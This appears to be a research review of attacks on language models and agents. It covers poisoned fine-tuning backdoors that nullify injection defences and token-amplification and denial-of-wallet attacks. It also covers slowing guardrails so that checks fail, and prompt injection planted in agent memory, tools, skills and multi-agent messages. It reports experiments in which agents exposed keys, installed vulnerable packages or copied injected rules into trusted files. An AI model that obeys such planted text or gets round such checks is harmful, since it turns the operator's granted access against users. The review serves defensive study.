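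Two guardrails that inspected the agents' observations and actions at run time made almost no difference. In the environment-poisoning tests, the attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time. Another defence, Watch the Weights, looks for unusual activity linked to the changes fine-tuning made in a model. It detected every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. The researchers had calibrated it on data that differed from the agents' real tasks, as an operator might have to do, and it could well perform better with a closer match.

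### Undoing a defence against prompt injection

An attacker can also use a backdoor to prepare for an ordinary prompt injection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, studied two defences that developers apply through extra training. StruQ trains a model on inputs that have a stray instruction in the data section, each paired with a correct answer that ignores the instruction. SecAlign adds an incorrect answer that obeys the instruction and uses DPO to make the model prefer the correct one.

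The researchers poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B. The poisoned examples taught each model to follow any instruction marked by the trigger and ignore the user's request. The researchers began the defensive training after this backdoor was in place.

In one test, the injected instruction told the model to output the address of a phishing site. Against models defended with SecAlign, ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but with the backdoor the rate was about 98% on all three models. StruQ, the other defence, was weaker against some ordinary injections, and the backdoored attack got past it at least 96% of the time. In another test, the injected instructions were simple questions unrelated to phishing, and the models answered them at least 90% of the time despite either defence, so an attacker could plant such a backdoor before deciding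 what to use it for.

Results varied more for other injected instructions. SecAlign reduced the success rate on Mistral to 50% when the instruction asked for an advertisement. Success with the backdoor ranged from 59% to 89% when the instruction asked for a password that the system prompt told the model to protect. Ordinary injections got the password from the SecAlign version of Mistral more than half the time, so the backdoor added little on that model.

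The attack's success depended on the amount of poison. On Qwen2, lowering the poison rate from 2% to 0.5% made no significant difference to the phishing attack. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time on the undefended model and about 7% of the time with StruQ. Chen and colleagues measured only the text the models produced and gave them no tools to misuse. Their work shows that poisoning can disable a defence that agents might rely on, but whether this would lead to a harmful action has to be inferred.

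### A blind spot in security automation

Security teams have begun to use language models to sort alerts. An attacker who poisons one of these models could make it ignore the alerts that would reveal a later intrusion. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to classify alerts as malicious or benign. They added 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled benign, to a dataset of 1,000. In a separate test, both models classified every malicious alert from that user as benign.

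This is limited evidence of a targeted backdoor, partly because the alerts were synthetic and very simple. Even when trained on clean data, Llama missed 20% of this user's malicious alerts and Qwen missed 71%, so poisoning explains only part of the failure.

The accuracy figures are also suspicious. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7% on the validation set, while the untrained Qwen model scored 17.3%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the untrained model labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labelled every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report a separate result for malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the poisoned models missed those too. If they missed every malicious alert, they had no targeted blind spot, and a security team would probably notice the missing alerts.

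### Does later training wash the poison out?

The position paper *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, February 2025) argues that much of the research on data poisoning exaggerates the practical threat. One of its objections is that language models are trained in many stages, with different data and methods, and later stages can dilute or overwrite the poison. After training, examples that a user includes in a prompt may also counteract it.

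Several of the later experiments support them, and several don't:

| Source | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Attack success near zero |
| Chen and colleagues, 0.1% poison | Following marked instructions | StruQ | About 7% |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching from English to German | More pretraining | Slow decline |
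| Chen and colleagues, 2% poison | Following marked instructions | SecAlign | About 98% on the phishing test |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking user data | Fine-tuning on clean examples | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking user data | Reinforcement learning | 99.6% |

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report results that also support the sceptics. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lowest rate, the largest model kept about a fifth of it. But this kind of preference needs no trigger and affects answers to ordinary questions, so clean training may have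 more opportunity to correct it than to correct a backdoor.

DPO on clean data removed the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but SecAlign, which also uses it, left the one planted by Chen and colleagues almost intact. The amount of poison may explain much of this difference. Sanderson's team poisoned at most about 180 fine-tuning examples in the DPO comparison, while Chen's poisoned 2,000. When Chen's team poisoned only 100, defensive training worked, but they tested this with StruQ, not SecAlign.

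It probably also matters whether the later training penalises the planted behaviour. Sanderson's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which preference training teaches it not to do. Boisvert and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded task completion and never penalised leaks. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Evidence on whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training is especially limited. Souly and colleagues did not test theirs against realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted theirs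 during pretraining.

The sceptics are right that an attacker can't count on a backdoor surviving. Their argument is less reassuring for developers, because some backdoors do survive and are hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

### Access to the data, and the size of the models

The other objection from He and colleagues is that researchers assume the attacker can access the training data. Large developers seldom disclose their datasets, and they filter web text before using it and supervise the production of post-training data. Anthropic similarly says that getting material into a training set has been the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents they need.

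Graf and colleagues tried to measure this obstacle for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of these then passed the filters for one open training set. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in the training data was therefore

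0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At about that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting, but they didn't try it on live websites, and some sites have protections against automated comments that the archived pages don't show. Other developers may also filter their data differently. Some rewrite web text with a language model before training on it. In the team's tests, this removed gibberish poison, the type that Souly's main experiment used, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

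An attacker's access to training data is easier to imagine in post-training. A developer may download a fine-tuning dataset from a public site or hire outside contributors to label examples, and Chen and colleagues base their threat model on these two routes. Environment poisoning doesn't require access to the dataset, but the teacher agent still has to visit the attacker's page or use the attacker's tool. None of these experiments tested whether an outsider could carry out any of these attacks on a real developer.

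The models in these tests are also small. The largest open model has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. The only commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is several generations old. Bigger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but they also go through longer and more varied post-training, so the attacks could work better or worse on them.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 on a scenario in which a dormant backdoor, or a similar implant in an agent's memory or software, later causes destruction across many systems. Researchers had demonstrated the individual parts, but he found no public case of an attacker carrying out the whole sequence. He warned that separate laboratory successes do not prove the complete attack would work, since the success rate from one experiment may not hold under the conditions of the next.

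## What does disruption during operation add?

Runtime disruption lets an attacker harm an AI system without access to its training data. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a service with requests, and operators can respond by limiting requests per user. AI systems have a further weakness, because two requests of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that exploit this weakness with older attacks on software, in which a short, carefully chosen input makes a program take its slowest path. Filters that count requests or measure their size often miss such inputs.

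### Why some inputs cost more

A language model writes its answer one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. Each token takes another pass through the model, so a 2,000-token answer takes roughly ten times as much computation to generate as a 200-token one. Operators set a maximum length, but it is often far above what users need. Gu and colleagues cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, much longer than a typical translation. In tests of three translation systems, changing a single character or token of the input increased processing time by 85% to 3,153%.

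Research on these attacks goes back to sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2021. These inputs often increased the energy use and response time of language models about 30 times, mostly because the models had to process and generate more tokens. In one demonstration, a cloud translator took 6 seconds to respond instead of 1 millisecond. The effect on image models was weaker, and a later team could not reproduce the original results, measuring an energy increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers.

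Reasoning models give attackers more opportunity for disruption because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Gu and colleagues describe one attack, ReasoningBomb, that produced an average of 18,759 tokens per request, six to seven times as many as normal requests produce. In another, OverThink, the attacker places distracting problems in material the model reads. The model still answers the user's question correctly but may generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens.

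Agents multiply the cost again by calling the model repeatedly. Each call usually includes the results of earlier tool calls, so the model processes the same text many times. If an agent starts with P tokens of input, each tool result adds T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls, the total input is

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T.

With P = 1,000 and T = 500, ten calls use 32,500 input tokens and twenty use 115,000, so doubling the number of calls makes the input about 3.5 times as large. Input grows the same way in long, legitimate tasks, which makes an attack harder to recognise from its token use alone.

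### Amplification in agents

Three studies measured how much extra work an attacker could make an agent do. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a server that provides one of the agent's tools. The server delays the real result and draws the agent into a series of long, unnecessary calls. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a malicious skill, a package of instructions and code that a user installs to extend the OpenClaw agent. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a subscription business service who supplies a tool and a request that together keep the provider's agent checking whether a background process has finished.

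| Study | System | Baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | Six models in an agent emulator | The same tasks with honest tool servers | 65 to 658 times the output tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | Three commercial models in a full OpenClaw installation | Comparable normal requests | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens |
| Yu and colleagues | Four models on five business benchmarks, with simulated services | The original tasks | 1.4 to 60 times the tool calls |

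The largest ratios depend as much on the baseline as on the attack. In the emulator, the 658-fold increase took one model from 87 output tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase, about 65-fold, produced more text, taking another model from 1,298 tokens to 85,037.

Dong and colleagues' results are probably closer to what users of a real agent would experience. A normal OpenClaw request already used between about 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, partly because the software sends its own instructions and the descriptions of installed skills with every call. The models also took shortcuts, such as writing a short script to produce text the skill demanded. Gemini 2.5 Pro never generated more than 1,273 output tokens, yet its total input rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697. Most of its extra token use came from reprocessing old material.

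Yu and colleagues report that tool calls increased by a geometric mean of 10.3 times across the five business benchmarks. They chose the tasks, so this is not an estimate for typical office work. Some agents ran until they hit the test's limit, including one that went from five calls to the maximum of 200 and might have continued with a higher limit.

The control tests show that the two parts of the attack, the tool and the request, depend on each other. An agent made four calls when it had the attacker's tool but the original request, and it never used the tool. It made seven calls when it had the attacker's request but not the attacker's tool, and 40 when it had both and the background process was still unfinished.

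### Delay, lost service and the bill

A slow answer from an office assistant is mainly a nuisance. In two successful runs by Dong and colleagues, the attack added about 24 seconds with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 56 seconds with Gemini. A much shorter delay can matter in a vehicle. Gu and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack on a simulated self-driving car's camera system that led to crashes in about 95% of trials, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

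Slowing one component does not slow the whole system by the same factor. If a component normally accounts for a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower, provided that its parts run one after another. SlowTrack slowed object tracking 453.8 times on average but the whole camera system 28.4 times, as this formula predicts if tracking normally takes about 6% of the total. Whether the car then misses a deadline depends on how much time it had to spare.

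Laboratory figures may also overstate the danger to other vehicles. Monteuuis and colleagues retested four attacks that overload object detectors, not including SlowTrack. None transferred between versions or sizes of the YOLO model, so an attacker would have to know exactly which version and size the vehicle used.

Other users can lose service because many requests share the same hardware. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues ran normal requests alongside their attack and found that the normal requests progressed between 35% and 66% more slowly, depending on the model and benchmark. The attacked requests had filled much of the memory the system uses to track text in progress.

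A modest increase in load can have a large effect on a busy service. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems that answer easy inputs on a device and send difficult ones to a larger model in the cloud. By making easy inputs look difficult, the attack roughly doubled demand for the cloud model without adding any requests. When the service was near full capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users (the delay that only the slowest 1% of their requests exceed) became 2.3 to 12.8 times as long.

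The attacker may instead try to make the victim pay for unnecessary use of a metered service, which is called a "denial-of-wallet" attack in cloud computing. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive bulky results from a tool their operator has already approved. If the agent's software keeps those results in the conversation, the model provider charges for them again with every later call to the model.

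The 69 attack sessions with known prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Nine benign sessions averaged $0.014, and none cost more than $0.025, but they involved a different task, so the comparison is rough. At those averages, a thousand attack sessions would cost $820 instead of $14. Most companies could afford that, but an unattended agent could repeat the expense many times before anyone checks the bill.

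Zhang, Xia and colleagues also report that one session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call. This ratio is a poor measure of the attack, because the total exceeds the first call in any session with several calls. When they compared sessions of four turns each, attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as benign ones. The large bills therefore probably came mostly from longer sessions that accumulated more text.

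Agents often need old tool results, though deleting them would reduce the bill. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases after deletion. When short summaries replaced the full results, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another.

Users can easily miss a large bill when they get the right answer. In the emulator study, the attack succeeded and Llama 3.3 70B still completed its task in 96.2% of trials on one benchmark, close to its normal success rate of 98.1%. The paper describes this pattern as general, but another model fell from 95.4% to 76.3% on the same comparison. Some of that drop may come from trials in which the attack failed. Three monitors that looked for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because the extra work looked like part of the task.

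Dong and colleagues also recorded a case in which the strongest version of the attack raised the user's cost per request with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about $0.19 to about $1.01, and the model failed to return the expected result. In OverServe, the company that offers the agent bears the extra cost, since its customers pay a subscription whatever their requests cost. A spending cap limits the loss in both cases, but an attacker who uses up the cap can still stop the legitimate task.

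### Slowdown planted during training

Attackers can also prepare a runtime disruption by poisoning the model during training. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) distinguishes poisoning that makes training use more computing resources from poisoning that makes the finished model use more when it runs. Only the second kind disrupts the model during operation.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) introduced a poisoning attack that increases the energy a model uses when it runs. Many of the intermediate values in a neural network are zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve them. A sponge-poisoned model produces fewer zeros, so these chips use more energy on every input, including those from ordinary users.

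According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates could raise energy use by up to 57% in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. The model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of normal. That increase could drain a battery-powered sensor early, but the attack would achieve much less on ordinary graphics processors, which generally do not skip zeros. The attacker also needs influence over the training process, for instance when a company outsources training. Gaining that influence is harder than inserting a few bad documents into a dataset.

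Denial-of-service poisoning aims to make a language model's answers extremely long. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues first asked seven models directly for extremely long outputs. The models refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens. The researchers traced this to fine-tuning, in which a model learns from training examples how long its answers should be.

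They then spent less than a dollar fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long answer. On similar requests, the model's average output rose from about 490 tokens to its maximum of 16,384. Its scores on two sets of ordinary questions did not change, and its answers stayed about the same length, so a routine quality test would have missed the problem.

The single poisoned example made up 10% of this training set, and the attacker supplied the other nine examples too. If a company fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples, one poisoned example might be too diluted to have the same effect. Gao and colleagues also designed a version with a backdoor, in which agents get stuck or repeat actions when a trigger appears. That version assumes the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process.

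This is the clearest published link between data poisoning and runtime disruption. The same kind of request ran about 33 times as long after poisoned fine-tuning as after clean fine-tuning, so the poisoning made the disruption possible. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining is a related case, although it made the output useless instead of slow. None of these experiments continues the attack to agent misuse.

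### Three roles in a sequence

Experiments provide strong evidence that attackers can disrupt AI systems as the final aim of an attack. Researchers have measured longer delays, higher bills and slower service for other users, and Gao and colleagues have shown that an earlier poisoning step can set up the disruption. Most of the evidence comes from emulators, simulations and the researchers' own installations, so it shows what attackers could do but gives little indication of how often they do it.

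Disruption could also distract defenders while another attack proceeds. Security teams know this tactic from ordinary networks, and the false alarms that Smith and Ingram describe could serve the same purpose. But the agent studies measured tokens, calls, costs and delays, not whether anyone overlooked a second attack because of the first, so they leave the tactic untested for AI systems. A proper test would compare how often defenders miss an intrusion with and without the disruption.

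A distraction could also work against the attacker, because it has to attract attention and the tool-call attacks work best when nobody notices them. An obvious outage might lead defenders to examine the system more closely.

The third possibility is that disruption removes a safety check. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found in experiments that attackers can slow down guardrails based on language models enough to delay the agents that depend on them. Whether a harmful action goes through when the check is late depends on how the operator has configured the system.

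Data can also go uninspected when a system drops some of it to stay responsive. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models. With common protections in place, the chain either slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or discarded 96.7% of its data. If a system discarding that much data were monitoring for threats, most of its input would go unexamined, although Gu and colleagues did not test a follow-up attack.

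### When the check does not answer

An operator has to decide what happens if a guardrail takes too long. A fail-open system lets the agent's action proceed, so users can keep working but a harmful action may go through unchecked. A fail-closed system blocks the action, which prevents that harm but also stops legitimate work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out that if operators limit the guardrail's time or tokens, they still have to choose what happens when it reaches the limit.

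Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on which actions are waiting when the check fails. Let q be the share of those actions that are harmful, H the loss from allowing a harmful action and D the loss from blocking a legitimate one. The expected loss per action is qH if the system fails open and (1 − q)D if it fails closed.

Suppose blocking a legitimate action causes a loss of D, and a harmful action causes a loss 1,000 times as large. During an ordinary outage, perhaps one waiting action in 10,000 is harmful. The expected loss per action is then 0.1D for failing open and almost D for failing closed, so failing open gives the smaller loss. If an attacker causes the timeouts and half of the waiting actions are harmful, the expected loss is 500D for failing open and 0.5D for failing closed. An operator who estimates the harmful share, q, from past outages could therefore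 make the wrong choice, because an attacker can make the check fail just when a harmful action is waiting.

Failing closed also has a weakness, because an attacker who only wants to stop the service can make the check time out. Gu and colleagues similarly warn that when a system declines to act because it cannot verify that an input is safe, an attacker can disrupt it by triggering that response repeatedly.

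The operator can choose differently for different actions. Letting an agent read a public web page without a check is much less risky than letting it make a payment without one, so web page reads could fail open while payments fail closed. If a machine is already moving, blocking its next command may be dangerous. A vehicle needs a safe way to stop, and even if it stops safely, the attacker will have put it out of service.

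## How are deployed agents turned against their operators?

An attacker can misuse an agent without breaking into anything, because the operator has already given the agent access to email, files or payments. The attacker only has to get the agent to read text that changes how it uses that access.

The agent may treat the text as an instruction, as in the prompt injections described earlier, or as evidence. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob can't log in. An outsider has written in the support logs that Bob is a verified administrator who should have higher privileges. The agent accepts this, gives Bob administrator rights and records them in its memory. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests because of that record.

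False evidence is probably harder to keep out than false instructions. A help-desk agent could ignore every command it finds in a log and still do its job, but it has to rely on some of the log's facts to investigate anything.

### How permissions limit the harm

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The harm depends on that authority as well as on the model. If the agent acts on a hostile message with probability p, and L is the largest loss its permissions allow, the expected loss per message is at most

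p × L.

Suppose one payment agent acts on 2% of hostile messages and can send up to $10,000, while another acts on 20% but can send only $100. The expected losses per hostile message are at most $200 and $20, so the second agent is safer to deploy even though it is ten times easier to fool. Operators can change the maximum loss by changing an agent's permissions, but they can only estimate how often it will act on hostile messages, which depends partly on the attacker's skill.

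L is harder to work out than it looks, because a series of permitted actions can do harm that no single action would. For example, an agent that handles a company's supplier payments might be allowed to update suppliers' details and pay approved bills, both routine tasks. An attacker can steal a payment by getting the agent to change a supplier's account details before a bill is due. Both the update and the later payment are permitted, and the payment is made out to a known supplier for the right amount, so checking the payment alone would reveal nothing unusual. Catching the fraud would also require checking where the new account details came from.

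*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites an earlier observation that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative tasks but together amount to a ransomware attack. The paper's test therefore counts an injection as successful if it makes an agent call a specified tool unrelated to the user's task, even if the call is harmless. A model that refuses only obviously harmful requests might still carry out every step of such an attack.

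### Memory files that the agent trusts

An ordinary prompt injection loses its effect when the session ends, but the agent's memory can preserve it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misrepresents the user's preferences about where to send invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false preference might also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

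In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once hostile text is already in an agent's files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with files of project rules and personal preferences. Before each test, they planted one hostile instruction, then gave the agent an ordinary task. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with two models. The planted instructions were meant to make the agent add code that exposes the user's private key, install a software package with known vulnerabilities, or recommend a particular credit card. The table gives attack success rates over ten trials.

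| Model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns are not directly comparable. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the stronger model in each pair, never exposed the key, but both usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2's zero for installations is misleading because it treated the instruction as legitimate but didn't run the installation. In one case it copied the instruction into a more trusted file that loads automatically and told the user to install the package.

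Ten trials are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that works 25% of the time would fail all ten trials in about 6% of such tests. When the researchers repeated the key test on Haiku as the first part of a longer experiment, the rate was 60% instead of 80%.

In that longer experiment, the agent did a task that gave the attack an opportunity, then an unrelated task, then another task like the first. Haiku's rate of exposing the key rose from 60% to 100%. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to hostile code that the first task left in the project, where it looked like accepted practice. That explanation is plausible, but the rise could be partly due to chance.

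Models that refused an instruction often left it in the file. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction about the key was still there at the end of all ten sequences. It usually identified the credit card rule as a likely injection and ignored it, but it asked the user before deleting anything, and the rule stayed in the file nine times out of ten. Asking first is reasonable, but if the user switches to a cheaper model for the next session, that model will read the same file. The two Codex models deleted the instruction about the key more often, and sometimes replaced it with a security rule.

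### How hostile text gets into memory

Gadgil and colleagues also tried to make agents write outside content into their own trusted files, but report that this rarely worked and give no success rate. Other researchers found it much easier. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a single email changed an agent's memory and later behaviour in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they had kept only cases in which the false memory was known to work once planted. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average across two agents, with higher rates for agents that read and write memory more aggressively.

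Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each system writes to memory. In *Bad Memory*, the agent had to decide to edit a file that it treated as authoritative. Matsuoka describes research that identified other channels, including the conversion of past experience into reusable procedures and compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation. In MemoryDojo, the software passes a record of each finished session, including whatever the tools returned, to the memory system. Hostile text can therefore enter memory without the agent choosing to save it.

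Yang and colleagues used this arrangement to compare five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Four systems stored the text in some form in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, stored it in 61%. A-MEM retrieved the text for 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti retrieved it for only 33%.

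The researchers then used another model to revise the hostile text for each memory system, based on trial runs. The revised text had these effects:

| Memory system | Attack success in the first session | Share of later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 21% | 40% |
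| Memora | 25% | 30% | 67% |

With every system, the attack succeeded more often in a later task than in the session where the text arrived. The unrevised text succeeded more often in the session where it arrived, so the difference is a result of optimising for delayed effects. If an agent behaves normally after reading a suspicious document, its operator therefore can't conclude that it is safe.

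These runs began with an empty memory, which makes the attack easier because the agent has no harmless entries to retrieve instead of the hostile text. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, the hostile text affected at most about 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, 45% of runs still contained at least one affected task, partly because runs averaged about 22 tasks each.

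### Retrieved documents and past successes

A hostile text in a shared document store can affect many users. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Zou and colleagues in which a handful of planted texts corrupted a retrieval system's answers at high rates. It also describes research by Lin and colleagues that split an attacker's aim into fragments that each looked harmless. A filter that inspects one record at a time misses this kind of attack.

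The planted material doesn't have to contain a command. In MemoryGraft, which Matsuoka describes, researchers added false entries to an agent's store of successfully completed tasks. When a similar task came up, the agent retrieved those entries and imitated the harmful procedure in them.

### Spread between agents

Many companies divide work among several agents, with an orchestrator that assigns tasks and combines the results. An attacker can use one agent to reach another, because one agent's output becomes another's input. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a hostile tool result that makes a compliance agent approve everything. The orchestrator accepts the approval and passes it on without checking it. A filter on the system's outside inputs doesn't inspect that internal message.

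Paul and Nandy tested 14 attack methods on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, making 50 attempts per method with different hostile texts. The agents' system prompts included instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Route | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Tool results and tool descriptions | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| Cascading through the orchestrator | 28% |
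| The user's own input | 19% |

In a cascading attack, a compromise in one place disrupts how the orchestrator routes tasks, combines results or ends the job, which can corrupt the whole workflow. The difference between 31% and 28% is too small to matter because the figures rest on four and three methods respectively.

These results are good evidence that hostile instructions can pass from one agent to another despite warnings in the system prompts, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The researchers tested one system with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all several generations old. For each method, they reported only the highest of the three models' rates, so the averages overstate how vulnerable a typical model was. They had also revised texts that failed in early rounds. However, the final texts were fixed, and an attacker who kept adapting might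 do better.

The 31% may also cover only the second step of an attack, because Paul and Nandy define the message attacks as starting from an agent that is already compromised. If so, an attacker who started with a hostile tool result would complete both steps about 0.43 × 0.31 ≈ 13% of the time. A larger system would give the attacker more agents to target, but also more steps that could fail.

### Tools and skills from third parties

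A tool can influence an agent before the agent uses it. The model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, and whoever writes a description can include instructions in it. In Paul and Nandy's test, hostile descriptions or parameter definitions succeeded in 42% of attempts. An operator who inspects only what tools return would miss these attacks.

Skills carry a further risk because their code can change files without having to influence the model. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered the memory files that Claude Code used in every project. The change persisted across sessions and restarts until Anthropic fixed the flaw. Installing the package was the first stage of the attack, and it made misuse possible in later sessions. The security company Snyk has also documented attackers using malicious skills to edit agents'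 memory files outside the laboratory.

Users can create the same problem by copying configuration files that other people have published. Pasting such a file into a workspace gives the agent all the file's instructions, which it will probably treat as the user's own.

### Can training solve prompt injection?

Some people expect better-trained models to learn to ignore hostile instructions, and recent models have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

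Human attackers are also finding agents harder to compromise. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, March 2026) reported on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them. By the autumn, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

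The opposing view is that prompt injection comes from a lasting flaw in the design of language models, which have no separate channel for data. Adding that separation to databases largely solved SQL injection. Training can make a model less likely to confuse instructions with data, but it can't guarantee that the model never will. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

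Kurakin and colleagues tested this with a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents shared notes while they searched for text that would make a target model call an unrelated tool. They had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so the results measure the models' own resistance. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the targets resisted in these shares of scenarios:

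| Target model | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The large gap between Argon and the other models supports the case for training. But Argon had resisted every attack within 150 attempts when the attacker was one of the weaker Gemini models, so a perfect score against today's attackers may not last as attackers get better models.

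The test made attacks easier than most would be in practice. An outsider can seldom make hundreds of attempts at the same target and see how close each one came, unless they can practise on their own copy of the product. The unrelated tool calls were also usually harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them than to refuse an obvious theft. With external defences on and only 25 attempts per scenario, a version of the attack using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios from another benchmark.

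The number of attempts matters in other tests as well. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 was much lower, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others, and an average can hide the few where an agent is easy to fool.

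A model's resistance to attack also depends on its task and on how the attack reaches it. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more vulnerable to attacks that arrived through tools and outside content than to direct ones.

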